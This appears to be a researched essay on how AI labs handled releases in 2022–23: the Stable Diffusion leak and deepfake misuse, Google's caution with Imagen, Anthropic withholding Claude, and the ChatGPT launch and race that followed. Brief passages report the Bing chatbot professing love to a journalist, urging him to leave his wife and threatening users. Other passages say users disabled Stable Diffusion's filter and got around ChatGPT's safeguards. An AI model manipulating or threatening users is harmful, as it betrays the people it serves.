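Patrick Esser of the start-up Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion. The model removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, which takes much less computing than working on every pixel. Stability AI reported in *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that the model needed under 10 gigabytes of graphics memory and took a few seconds per picture, so it could run on a good home computer. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from DALL-E 2 was that "they released the whole thing".

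Stability AI had planned a short staged release. On 10 August it offered the weights to researchers (about 1,000, according to ActuIA) and promised a public release soon. Somebody leaked the model on the anonymous message board 4chan, where users made pornographic fakes of celebrities. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August. OpenAI had worried about leaks when it shared GPT-2 with four research groups, and Stability AI was sharing its model with far more people.

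The public release followed on 22 August, with a licence that made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and a classifier that removed unwanted pictures. Neither could do much to stop a determined user. Mind Matters (2022) noted that people could switch the classifier off. It also quoted Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, calling the leak "unfortunate".

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) provides the best measurement of later misuse. It found almost 35,000 altered versions of open image models on two large sites, each made to depict a particular real person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 examined closely, 96% depicted women, and many had descriptions signalling that they were for sexual images. Someone with a powerful home computer could make such a version in about 15 minutes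 from as few as 20 photographs of the victim.

Some of these versions came from Flux, another open model released in August 2024, rather than Stable Diffusion. People had also made sexual fakes with Photoshop long before either model existed. But anyone who wants to retrain a model on photographs of a classmate needs its weights, and neither OpenAI nor Google had published theirs. Hawkins and colleagues add that output filters often make such images harder to produce with closed models. They counted only public files, not those in private groups, so the true number is probably higher.

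Civitai, which hosted most of these files, later promised to remove them all, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. Removing them from the site does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

### How Google loosened its hold on Imagen

Google barely reacted to Stable Diffusion at first. On 2 November 2022, ten weeks after the weights became public, it announced two small Imagen demos for AI Test Kitchen, the app where it was already testing LaMDA. Neither demo let users type their own prompts. In one, users chose a theme such as pumpkins or denim, and Imagen drew buildings for a toy city. In the other, they picked a material and clothes for a small monster and made it dance.

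Josh Woodward, a product director at Google, told The Verge (2022) that the company wanted feedback and wanted to see how people would break its systems. But such tight limits left users few ways to do that. Requests for images such as a pumpkin-themed airport could reveal little about harassment or fake news, the risks Google had named in May. OpenAI opened its DALL-E API the following day.

By early 2024 Google had released ImageFX, which used a newer model, Imagen 2, to generate images from free-text prompts. Google wrote in *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* that it had invested in the safety of the training data from the outset and added technical guardrails. If so, it had worked on the problem it cited in 2022, which counts in favour of its stated reasons. By June 2025 it was selling access to Imagen 4 through an API (Fortin, Vernade and Odoom, 2025, *Imagen 4 is now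 available in the Gemini API and Google AI Studio*).

Google took about 20 months to get from the Imagen paper to ImageFX, while OpenAI took less than six months to move DALL-E 2 from a private preview to open sign-up. Concern about what people would make with a Google product explains part of Google's delay better than fear of misuse alone. Fear of misuse should have eased in August 2022, when anyone could download a roughly similar model, yet in November Google still let users generate only toy cities and monsters.

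### What Google's caution prevented

After Stable Diffusion's release on 22 August 2022, withholding Imagen could not keep image generation away from people who wanted to abuse it, because they had a free model with no company monitoring its use. Google's own paper may even have slightly undermined its caution, since Stability AI credited "insights" from both Imagen and DALL-E 2. OpenAI's earlier openness helped too, because Stability AI chose attractive training pictures with a tool based on CLIP, whose weights OpenAI had published. But the two 2022 papers probably had little effect. Esser and Rombach had already developed the method behind Stable Diffusion, and Saharia and colleagues had tested Imagen against an earlier version of it in May.

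Google's defenders can reply that a company is responsible for the harm its own product does, whatever others release. If every developer excused itself by pointing to the least careful one, the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone. Google could also have given Imagen to a huge audience, including many people who would never install Stable Diffusion. Jack Clark's point that easy interfaces make abuse more common supports this concern.

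They can add that Stable Diffusion was weaker than Imagen. Raters had strongly preferred Imagen to the earlier model from Esser and Rombach, and a system that follows detailed instructions and writes legible signs would be more useful for forging a news photograph. The size of the gap by August is uncertain. The Verge judged the two models equal in quality, but outsiders could not test Imagen properly because Google kept it secret. The argument is also weaker for sexual deepfakes, since Imagen drew people comparatively badly and abusers relied on downloading a model and retraining it.

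Both replies are good reasons for Google not to publish Imagen's weights. They are weaker reasons to refuse all public use, because Google could have run Imagen on its own servers with filters, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2. That approach allowed some misuse, but OpenAI could close accounts and fix faults that users found. Google's extra caution probably prevented little harm, and the public waited more than a year longer to use Imagen freely.

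## Anthropic's decision not to launch Claude in 2022

In 2022 Anthropic trained a chatbot called Claude and kept it inside the company until after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. OpenAI had mostly worried about what people would do with GPT-2, and Google about what its chatbots might say to users. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company held Claude back mainly because a launch might have started a race. If he is right, this is the clearest case from these years of a lab holding back a product to avoid rushing its competitors, though almost all the evidence about the motive comes from Anthropic.

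Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president for research. He and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for Time magazine. By the summer of 2022 the company had about 50 people.

### When Anthropic trained Claude, and why it waited

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a long statement of the company's strategy, describes the decision in two sentences. Anthropic published it on 8 March 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out. Perrigo gave a longer account after interviewing Amodei and nine senior employees. Amodei told the story again in February 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Nikhil Kamath, transcribed as The Singju Post's *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026). That June, Reuters included a short version in a story about Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI, which ran as Daily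 Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026).

| Account | When Anthropic trained Claude | Condition of the model | Reason for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2023 | Spring 2022 | A first version | To use it for safety research; general wish not to speed up AI progress |
| Perrigo, 2024 | Summer 2022 | Training just finished, safety testing still under way | Worry about the consequences, above all a race |
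| Amodei in The Singju Post, February 2026 | 2022, before ChatGPT | An "early version" | An arms race would leave too little time to build safely |
| Reuters in Daily Sabah, June 2026 | Early 2022 | A first version | Safety research, citing Anthropic |

The dates could be compatible if Anthropic finished pre-training in the spring and turned the result into a usable assistant by the summer, but none of the accounts gives this explanation. The choice of date changes the length of the delay. Counting from spring, Anthropic had Claude for six to nine months before ChatGPT appeared, whereas Perrigo puts the decision only "some three months" before ChatGPT's release.

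The accounts also leave it unclear how finished the chatbot was. Perrigo reports that Claude was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen and that the team was in awe of it. Amodei himself more modestly called it "an early version". Both descriptions could be accurate, since a chatbot can amaze its developers before it is ready for the public.

The stated reasons for holding Claude back differ more. Safety testing checks whether Claude is fit to release, and should end when the model passes. Safety research uses Claude to learn how to make later systems safe, and could continue indefinitely, even after a launch. A lab that fears starting a race should wait until someone else starts one. Anthropic's explanation for eventually releasing Claude fits this last motive best. In March 2023 it wrote that it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between the model and "the public state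 of the art" had narrowed. Amodei said in 2026 that the company had waited until someone else launched, and then reasoned that the arms race had begun. Neither statement mentions a test that Claude had failed in 2022 and later passed.

The timing is consistent with the motive but does not prove it, because a company that was not ready and then hurried to launch after a rival succeeded would have behaved in much the same way.

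### What rests on Anthropic's word

Amodei told Kamath that the decision was public and "well documented", but the documents rely on Anthropic or Amodei for the date of training, the quality of the model, the existence of a deliberate decision and the reasons for it. NDTV, for example, reported Amodei's 2026 account from the podcast.

Accounts from outsiders support parts of the story. Four people told Reuters that OpenAI heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot in mid-November 2022, so Anthropic did have something to hold back before ChatGPT. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, recalled discussing the company's plans with Amodei in late October 2022. He came away believing that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research, but release only second-best ones and let another lab go first. Branwen wrote this down much later, but if he remembered correctly, Amodei was already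 giving the race as a reason before ChatGPT and did not invent it afterwards to explain a missed opportunity.

Nobody outside the company has described the decision itself. It is not known who argued for a launch, what form the launch would have taken, or whether Anthropic had the computing power to serve the public. A memo or test results from that summer would make the account much stronger.

### Training a model in order to study it

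Anthropic was worried about a race but still built a powerful chatbot. In *Core views*, it argued that useful safety research needs the largest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself using a list of written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's performance changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will have to show convincing evidence of it, which probably requires having such a model.

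Anthropic acknowledged the downsides of this plan, writing that safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. To try to balance these concerns, it generally did not publish research that made models more capable, and it aimed to be careful about demonstrations, even those that revealed no methods.

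Anthropic held back Claude's release so that development could continue, and it never suggested that it had postponed training a model. It kept its methods and results private, as well as its weights and products. Ben Cottier had found that publicity about GPT-3's capabilities encouraged other labs to build similar models more than anything else did, so a lab that stayed quiet was withholding information that mattered to competitors.

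However, such secrecy is hard to keep. Perrigo describes critics who think building frontier models adds to competitive pressure even if the builder does good safety research. OpenAI's reaction to the rumours in November 2022 is an example of what they fear.

### Amodei's prisoner's dilemma

Amodei compared the choice he faced in 2022 to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory. Two prisoners each decide whether to betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they are worse off than if both had stayed silent.

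Two labs with unreleased chatbots face the same problem if a race would harm them both. Each pair in the table lists Lab A's payoff first and Lab B's second. The numbers are made up, and only their ranking matters.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A launches** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B waits, Lab A gets 3 by waiting too, but 4 by launching alone and taking the market. If Lab B launches, Lab A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by launching. Launching is better for Lab A in both cases. Lab B reasons the same way, so both launch and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting.

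One firm can't prevent a race by holding back its product if any rival has a comparable one and gains by launching it whatever the first firm does. The firm that waited then gets the lowest payoff. The more labs there are, the more likely it is that one will launch. If three other labs could launch, and each had an independent 80% chance of waiting another year, the chance that all three would wait is about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI, Google and DeepMind all had chatbots or were close to having them.

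The table makes Anthropic's position look somewhat worse than it was, because it assumes that both labs choose only once and at the same time. Anthropic could wait to see what others did and then follow. Its risk was coming second, which hurts a business but seldom ruins it.

Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by cooperating as long as the other player does and retaliating if the other defects. This requires each player to see what the other is doing. Anthropic held Claude back without telling anyone, so its competitors could not hold back their own models in response.

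A lab's preferences might also differ from those in the table. If it feared a race enough, it would prefer that both labs wait rather than launch alone. It would then have no reason to launch while it trusted its rival to wait, but merely suspecting that the rival was about to launch could lead it to launch too. Reliable information about rivals would then help a good deal to prevent a race. It would help little in the original dilemma, because there each lab prefers to launch even when it knows the other will wait.

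Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted to "change the ecosystem so there is no prisoner's dilemma", which in the table means changing the payoffs. Suppose a regulator fined any lab the equivalent of 2 points for launching before it met a safety standard. Launching alone would then bring 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 from waiting when the rival also waits. Launching alongside the rival would bring −1, less than the 0 from waiting while the rival launches. Both labs would wait until they met the standard, even if they cared only about their own payoffs.

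Anthropic hoped to influence other labs partly by example. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. These policies are all voluntary, and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Perrigo that the process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive" unless governments set the thresholds.

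### Was the delay a costly signal?

*Decoding Intentions* makes the most developed case for taking Anthropic's restraint seriously. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published the paper in October 2023 for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It examines how governments and companies can make others believe what they say about AI. Toner was also on OpenAI's board, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to how the paper compared OpenAI with Anthropic.

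Imbrie and his co-authors define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price, whether political, reputational or monetary, if it backs down or breaks its word. The price is what makes the signal believable. Any company can say that it cares about safety, whether or not it does, but an insincere company will be less willing to give up money to prove it. They distinguish four ways to create such a price:

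- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start, for example by building a large testing facility.
- **Installment costs** fall due later, as with a promise to keep submitting to inspections.
- **Reducible costs** are paid at the start but can be earned back, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

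Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classify the Claude delay as an installment cost. In their reading, Anthropic gave up future revenue that it could not recover, and by waiting for another company to launch a similar product, it showed that it wanted to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to set off. They thought Anthropic did this to encourage better industry norms and did not expect to win a larger market later.

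Perrigo thinks the decision not to launch Claude probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" and said the company had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. But what the decision shows about Anthropic's values depends on how much the company expected to lose in the summer of 2022. Hardly anybody then expected a chatbot to become one of the fastest-growing products in history, and OpenAI had considered waiting until March 2023 to release its own. Anthropic may have thought it was giving up only modest revenue and attention, in which case the decision would still count in its favour, but less.

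Anthropic may also have recovered some of what the delay cost it. Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety took the delay as proof that the company put safety above money and acclaim. By 2024 it had raised more than $7 billion. Jack Clark, now its policy chief, described "the essential bet of Anthropic" as showing that safer technology makes more money. A reputation for caution helps a company hire researchers and win over careful customers. If the delay contributed to that reputation, its cost counts as reducible, and the decision is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution permanently cost it money.

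The larger difficulty is that a signal has to reach somebody. OpenAI heard a rumour about Claude but could not have known that Anthropic meant to keep it private, and it hurried. The public learned of the decision in March 2023, when Anthropic was no longer holding Claude back. Anthropic had also made no promise in 2022, so it would have faced no penalty for changing its mind, and the CSET definition requires such a penalty. The delay was closer to an expensive action that the company later disclosed. It can still be evidence of Anthropic's character, but only for people who believe the company's account.

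Anthropic could have announced in mid-2022 that it had a powerful chatbot and would not release it. This would have shown competitors its restraint, but also that such a chatbot was possible. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-2, when its announcement encouraged others to copy the model. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* advises policymakers to consider whether, how and through which channels to reveal an ability. A lab might, for instance, tell its main competitors privately or let an outside body confirm that it was holding something back. There is no sign that Anthropic tried either in 2022.

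### A small company that may not have been ahead

Even if Amodei's motive was sincere, Anthropic may have had less to give up than his account suggests. It was a year-old start-up with about 50 employees. OpenAI was still limiting access to DALL-E 2 in the summer of 2022, after two years of running an API, and Anthropic had no comparable service. To launch Claude widely, Anthropic would have needed more computing power, filters and staff to handle abuse, which might have taken most of the three months left before ChatGPT launched.

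This objection applies more to a mass launch than to a small one. Anthropic could have offered Claude to a few hundred developers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, without a finished consumer product. But a small launch would probably have attracted less attention than ChatGPT, so deciding against it would have done less to prevent a race. Amodei's estimate that "the world probably gained a few months" depends on Claude having had roughly the effect ChatGPT did.

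Money may also explain part of the timing. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency firm FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic, and other early funders included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several of them shared the company's worries about AI, so in mid-2022 it had patient investors and could afford to wait. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. In *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argued that Anthropic released Claude because it needed money. The commenter recalled that Anthropic gave some outsiders access to Claude about two months after the bankruptcy and about a month before Google invested $300 million. Another participant doubted that Anthropic's need for money was the reason, given how much funding the company could attract.

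FTX's collapse did not oblige Anthropic to return the money, but it ended the hope of getting more from the same source. The collapse came 19 days before ChatGPT launched, so Anthropic gained two good reasons to release Claude in the same month, and the release date cannot show which mattered more.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic was ahead. Amodei had left OpenAI almost two years before, so "anything he had seen before" may not have included OpenAI's newest work. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Anthropic's statement compared Claude only with the public state of the art. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the statement, one reader suggested that Claude might have been ahead of everything available to the public but not of other labs' private models. Amodei more or less confirmed this in 2026, saying that "a couple of other companies could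 see the power of the models".

Anthropic may then have been some months ahead in products, but it probably had no lead in research. The decision still had merit, since it takes some discipline to let a competitor go first when that competitor has a similar product and may launch at any time. But one lab's restraint was least likely to prevent a race in this situation, because others could start one without Anthropic.

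Amodei called the episode "a one-time overhang". After ChatGPT launched, investors and the public knew what such chatbots could do, so no company could keep those abilities secret again.

### Claude's release in March 2023

Anthropic launched Claude publicly in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. Some of the first people to respond to *Core views* shared Anthropic's fears about AI and did not see why it was launching anything. One asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what purpose the launch served apart from adding to the race, and thought Anthropic should say so plainly if the purpose was to pay for safety research.

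The LessWrong reader also saw a conflict between Anthropic's statement and what an Anthropic employee had recently told them. The employee had said, more or less, that the company wanted to be near the front in AI capabilities so that its research would be relevant, but not at the very front, so as not to speed up the race. Yet the statement implied that Claude was still somewhat better than anything the public could use. This soon stopped being an issue because GPT-4 was clearly stronger than Claude, and Anthropic's models trailed OpenAI's best for the next year.

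### Had Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier?

The argument resumed in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3. By some measures its largest version, Opus, was the most capable AI system available to the public, ahead of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Some people in AI safety thought Anthropic had promised never to release a model more capable than its competitors' models.

Their main source was Moskovitz. According to participants in the 2024 LessWrong thread *Anthropic AI made the right call*, he had understood from Amodei that Anthropic had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Branwen's recollection of October 2022 is similar. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims more broadly that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that the company would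 release only second-best models, then advertised Claude 3 Opus as an advance without acknowledging any change of policy. The campaign group ControlAI includes the alleged pledge in *Artificial Guarantees*, its list of broken promises by AI companies, and contrasts it with Anthropic's claim that a later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "raises the industry bar for intelligence".

Anthropic staff replied in the LessWrong thread that there had been no such promise. One employee, who had worked in the field since before the company existed and had talked regularly to its senior people before joining, had heard the claim only once, third-hand. According to this employee, Anthropic's people did talk about thinking carefully about when to release models, but as general thoughts about strategy. The employee believed an honest misunderstanding had grown as people repeated this. Another participant found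 it implausible that anyone had relied on such a pledge, since hardly any company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment could keep it.

Others defended the release of Claude 3 itself. The post that opened the thread argued that a single company with the best model could charge high prices and attract enormous investment. If three companies had comparable models, investors would divide their money among them and expect lower profits, leaving less to spend on the next generation. This argument holds only if total investment stays about the same, which it did not. Amodei told Perrigo that training a leading model would cost around $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion for the next generation, and investors went on to finance several such companies at once.

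Neither side has produced documentary evidence about the promise. One participant in the thread, who was inclined to defend Anthropic, conceded that senior staff had privately given people this impression, "although nobody has quotes". Anthropic's written policies do not rule out having the best model. *Core views* explains Anthropic's past decisions about when to deploy Claude, and the Responsible Scaling Policy makes releases depend on safeguards, regardless of what competitors have. Amodei told Kamath in 2026 that the company tries "not to make too many promises" and to keep the ones it makes.

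The evidence suggests that in 2022 Anthropic's leaders intended to stay just behind the best public models, and that they described this intention firmly enough for a major investor to take it as a commitment. It is less likely that they had bound the company to it. People who praised the 2022 delay often treated it as a sign of how Anthropic would behave in future, but they had less reason to do so if staying behind was only a strategy for the conditions of 2022. The policy was also easy to keep while OpenAI had the stronger model, as it did from March 2023. The first real test of the policy was Claude 3, which Anthropic launched.

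## The ChatGPT launch and how rival labs responded

In the autumn of 2022 OpenAI, like Anthropic, had a strong model that the public could not use. It had finished training GPT-4 in August, and Sam Altman demonstrated the model at Bill Gates's home on 24 August, according to evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that The Verge collected and the site techyes reposted. OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 early in 2023, after months of testing. On 30 November 2022, after about two weeks of preparation, it launched ChatGPT, a free chatbot that ran on an older, weaker model.

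### An old model in a new form

OpenAI made ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which it had finished training in early 2022. The chat training followed the RLHF method of Ouyang and colleagues. The main change was that contractors wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could draw on replies that a model suggested. OpenAI mixed these conversations with its older examples of instructions and answers, which it rewrote as dialogue.

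Most of the ability that surprised the public was already available to software developers, who could pay to use close relatives of this model through OpenAI's API. Altman said in January 2023 that the model had been in the API for about ten months, and that he had expected somebody else to build a chatbot on it. ChatGPT offered that ability for free in a simple chat window, where people could ask follow-up questions without learning how to word a prompt.

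### Why OpenAI hurried

Few people at OpenAI expected much of the chatbot. Members of the team later told The Verge, in an article reposted by techyes (2024), that it had seemed risky because no chatbot had yet succeeded. They had seen its limitations and debated offering a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding instead. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, argued for keeping it general. Others wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development with the ability to browse the web and run code.

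The doubters prevailed at first, and Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on tools for particular fields, according to a Forbes article that Willison (2025) quotes. They returned to it in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and while Stable Diffusion was causing a stir in the industry. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it".

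The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose gave the first detailed account of how OpenAI came to release ChatGPT in a February 2023 column, which *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reproduces in full. In mid-November 2022, an OpenAI executive told staff to release "Chat with GPT-3.5" to the public within two weeks, and ChatGPT was ready thirteen days later. Three people with knowledge of the company told Roose that some executives worried rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 came out. Those executives also thought that feedback on an old model would help improve GPT-4.

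Roose did not say which rivals the executives had in mind, but later accounts name Anthropic. Four people told Reuters that in mid-November OpenAI heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot. Karen Hao, a journalist who had covered OpenAI for years, also writes in her 2025 book *Empire of AI* that executives heard Anthropic was testing a chatbot and would soon release it. Anthropic did have a chatbot, Claude, but by its own account it was deliberately keeping Claude private rather than preparing to release it.

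Roose spoke to insiders within about ten weeks of the launch, before anyone had much reason to improve the story, so his column is the best evidence that executives feared being beaten. Reuters has more witnesses to the part about Anthropic, but published their recollections more than three years later. Hao's book has the most detail, much of it from people she does not name. The same employees may have spoken to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Witnesses in Musk's lawsuit testified under oath about the launch, but the reported testimony is mostly about what OpenAI's board knew and does not settle whether the rumour caused the hurry.

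OpenAI also seems to have genuinely wanted feedback. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, a summary of a 2025 article in The Atlantic, says Altman wanted both to beat competitors and to see how people used the tool, and notes that some staff doubted whether it was ready. The desire for feedback explains why OpenAI wanted a release before GPT-4, but not the two-week deadline, which fear of a rival does explain.

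OpenAI also needed revenue. GeekWire, a technology news site that went through more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reports that people at OpenAI mentioned $100 million in revenue more than any other goal in 2022. Mira Murati, then a vice-president, testified that Altman had called this important for keeping Microsoft's investment, and the next round could be as large as $10 billion. This pressure probably made OpenAI more willing to launch products, but it is a weak explanation for ChatGPT, since the chatbot was free and expensive to run.

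### A "low-key research preview"

OpenAI's leaders told staff to think of ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview" rather than a product launch. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice its release, according to a November 2023 Atlantic article that Willison (2023) quotes. Others bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The night before the release, Brockman predicted that it would get no more than one Twitter thread with 5,000 likes. Altman announced it as an early demo with many limitations.

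OpenAI did not tell its board about the ChatGPT launch in advance. The board governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and its job was to protect OpenAI's mission. Board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley testified that they found out from Twitter, GeekWire reports. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Toner was less surprised because she was used to being told little, but she thought it showed that OpenAI had inadequate procedures for decisions that affected its mission. She had already described the launch on a podcast in 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*.

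A third director, Shivon Zilis, told the court that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she had reason to favour his side. But Altman himself said he had probably not emailed the board about the release, though he added that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He also described ChatGPT as a research preview that used existing technology.

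Altman had a reasonable case for treating the launch as minor, since the model was old and the company expected little from it. But OpenAI judged how much scrutiny ChatGPT needed by how new the model was, while its effects came from how many people used it and how rivals reacted. A director who worried about a race might have asked about rivals, although nothing suggests that any director would have predicted their response.

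OpenAI was also less restrictive with ChatGPT than it had been with DALL-E 2. Roose reports that some executives, including Altman, had found DALL-E 2's safeguards heavy-handed, and that the company gave ChatGPT more freedom to discuss politics, sex and religion. Users soon found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards.

### How many people came

ChatGPT passed a million users in five days, ten times the highest guess for its first week. Its user count at the end of January 2023 is less certain because the best-known figure is an outside estimate.

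| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | People using ChatGPT in January 2023 | The bank UBS, using web traffic estimates from Similarweb |
| More than 30 million | Users two months after launch | Two people with knowledge of OpenAI's figures, speaking to Roose |
| About 5 million | Visits a day | The same two people |
| 6 million | Daily active users, the most OpenAI could serve | A text message from Altman to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella |
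| 50 million | People OpenAI had turned away | The same text message |

Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, trusts the 30 million figure more than the 100 million, because Similarweb estimates traffic partly from data that some browser extensions collect. Altman's message, made public through the lawsuit, supports this view, since its 6 million daily users fits well with Roose's 5 million visits a day. The message may also explain part of the gap, because Similarweb counted people who found the website full as visitors, while OpenAI did not count them as users. The larger figure would then be a fair measure of interest but not of use. By any of these figures, OpenAI had badly underestimated demand.

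To keep up with the growth, engineers took computing power from other projects, but the service still failed often. An average conversation cost a few cents, which at this scale probably came to millions of dollars a week. In mid-January Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging and told him sooner was best. OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription on 1 February.

Altman tried to keep ChatGPT's success quiet. When Brockman tweeted in December that it had two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet, according to two people who saw the exchange and spoke to Roose. He worried that hype would provoke regulators and raise expectations for GPT-4. By then, competitors could already see the demand in the news and among their own employees, who were using ChatGPT.

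### Google moves from caution to "code red"

At first Google's leaders defended their caution. At a staff meeting in December, an employee asked whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity for Google, which had long had LaMDA. Jeff Dean replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a start-up if its chatbot gave wrong answers, and so had to move more conservatively, CNBC reported on 13 December. He and Sundar Pichai said Google had similar technology and intended to put it into products once it was reliable enough.

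Eight days later the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. Pichai had redirected several groups, and the company was reassigning people from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to develop AI products in time for its conference in May. Pichai later said on a Times podcast that he had not issued a code red himself, though he did not deny asking colleagues to hurry and said they might have used the phrase in emails.

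In January the Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to unveil more than 20 AI products during 2023 and demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features. Google would also "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing AI. Through a fast-track process called the Green Lane, it would push the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. The presentation is the clearest documentary evidence that competition changed Google's standard for release, as well as how hard it worked to meet the old standard. The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from daily management in 2019, returned to review the plans.

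The next few months brought a launch or an announcement every couple of weeks.

| Date (2023) | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Google | Announces Bard, a chatbot based on a small version of LaMDA, and gives it to selected testers |
| 7 February | Microsoft | Opens a waiting list for a chatbot in its search engine, Bing |
| 14 March | OpenAI and Anthropic | Release GPT-4 and Claude |
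| 16 March | Baidu | Presents Ernie Bot, a Chinese chatbot |
| 21 March | Google | Opens a waiting list for Bard in the United States and Britain |
| 20 April | Google | Announces the merger of its two main AI labs |
| 10 May | Google | Opens Bard in about 180 countries without a waiting list |

### The early mistakes of Bard and Bing

Google's first advertisement for Bard contained an error. It showed Bard's answer to a question about which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. The answer included the claim that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value that day.

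This seems to confirm what Dean had told employees about reputational risk, because ChatGPT had been making similar mistakes for ten weeks while its popularity grew. But the fall in the share price is hard to attribute to one wrong answer. Microsoft had demonstrated Bing the day before, and Google's event in Paris on the 8th had disappointed viewers. Investors may have sold because Google looked slow, in which case more caution would have made matters worse.

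Google employees who tried Bard before its public launch called it a "pathological liar" and asked the company not to release it, Bloomberg reported in April. Bloomberg also reported that reviewers had judged that Bard was not ready and could cause harm, and that Jen Gennai, who led the team responsible for AI principles, changed their assessment. Gennai replied that she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experiment with further safeguards. Either way, Google's leaders went ahead after hearing the kind of objection that had stopped them before. Their system was better than in May 2022, though, when Pichai thought the chatbot too toxic to release. Google also labelled Bard an experiment, much as OpenAI had called ChatGPT a preview.

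Bing's demonstration also contained errors, including invented figures in a summary of the clothing company Gap's results, but nobody pointed them out for about a week. Its behaviour in long conversations caused more alarm. In a two-hour exchange, it told Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife, and it threatened or insulted other users. Microsoft had some warning, because a user had complained on its support forum in November 2022 that a test version was rude.

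On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day, but it began to loosen the limits within days. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay in 2016, but it kept the Bing chatbot available. Tay had been an experiment with little commercial purpose, whereas Bing gave Microsoft its best chance in years to take business from Google. Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google. In March Microsoft reported that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, including people who used the search engine without the chatbot.

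### GPT-4's seven months of testing

OpenAI kept roughly to its planned release date for GPT-4 after ChatGPT's success. It released the model on 14 March 2023, about seven months after finishing its training. During those months, more than 50 outside experts looked for dangers in the model. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. In its safety documentation, OpenAI gave concern about a race between labs as one reason for taking so long.

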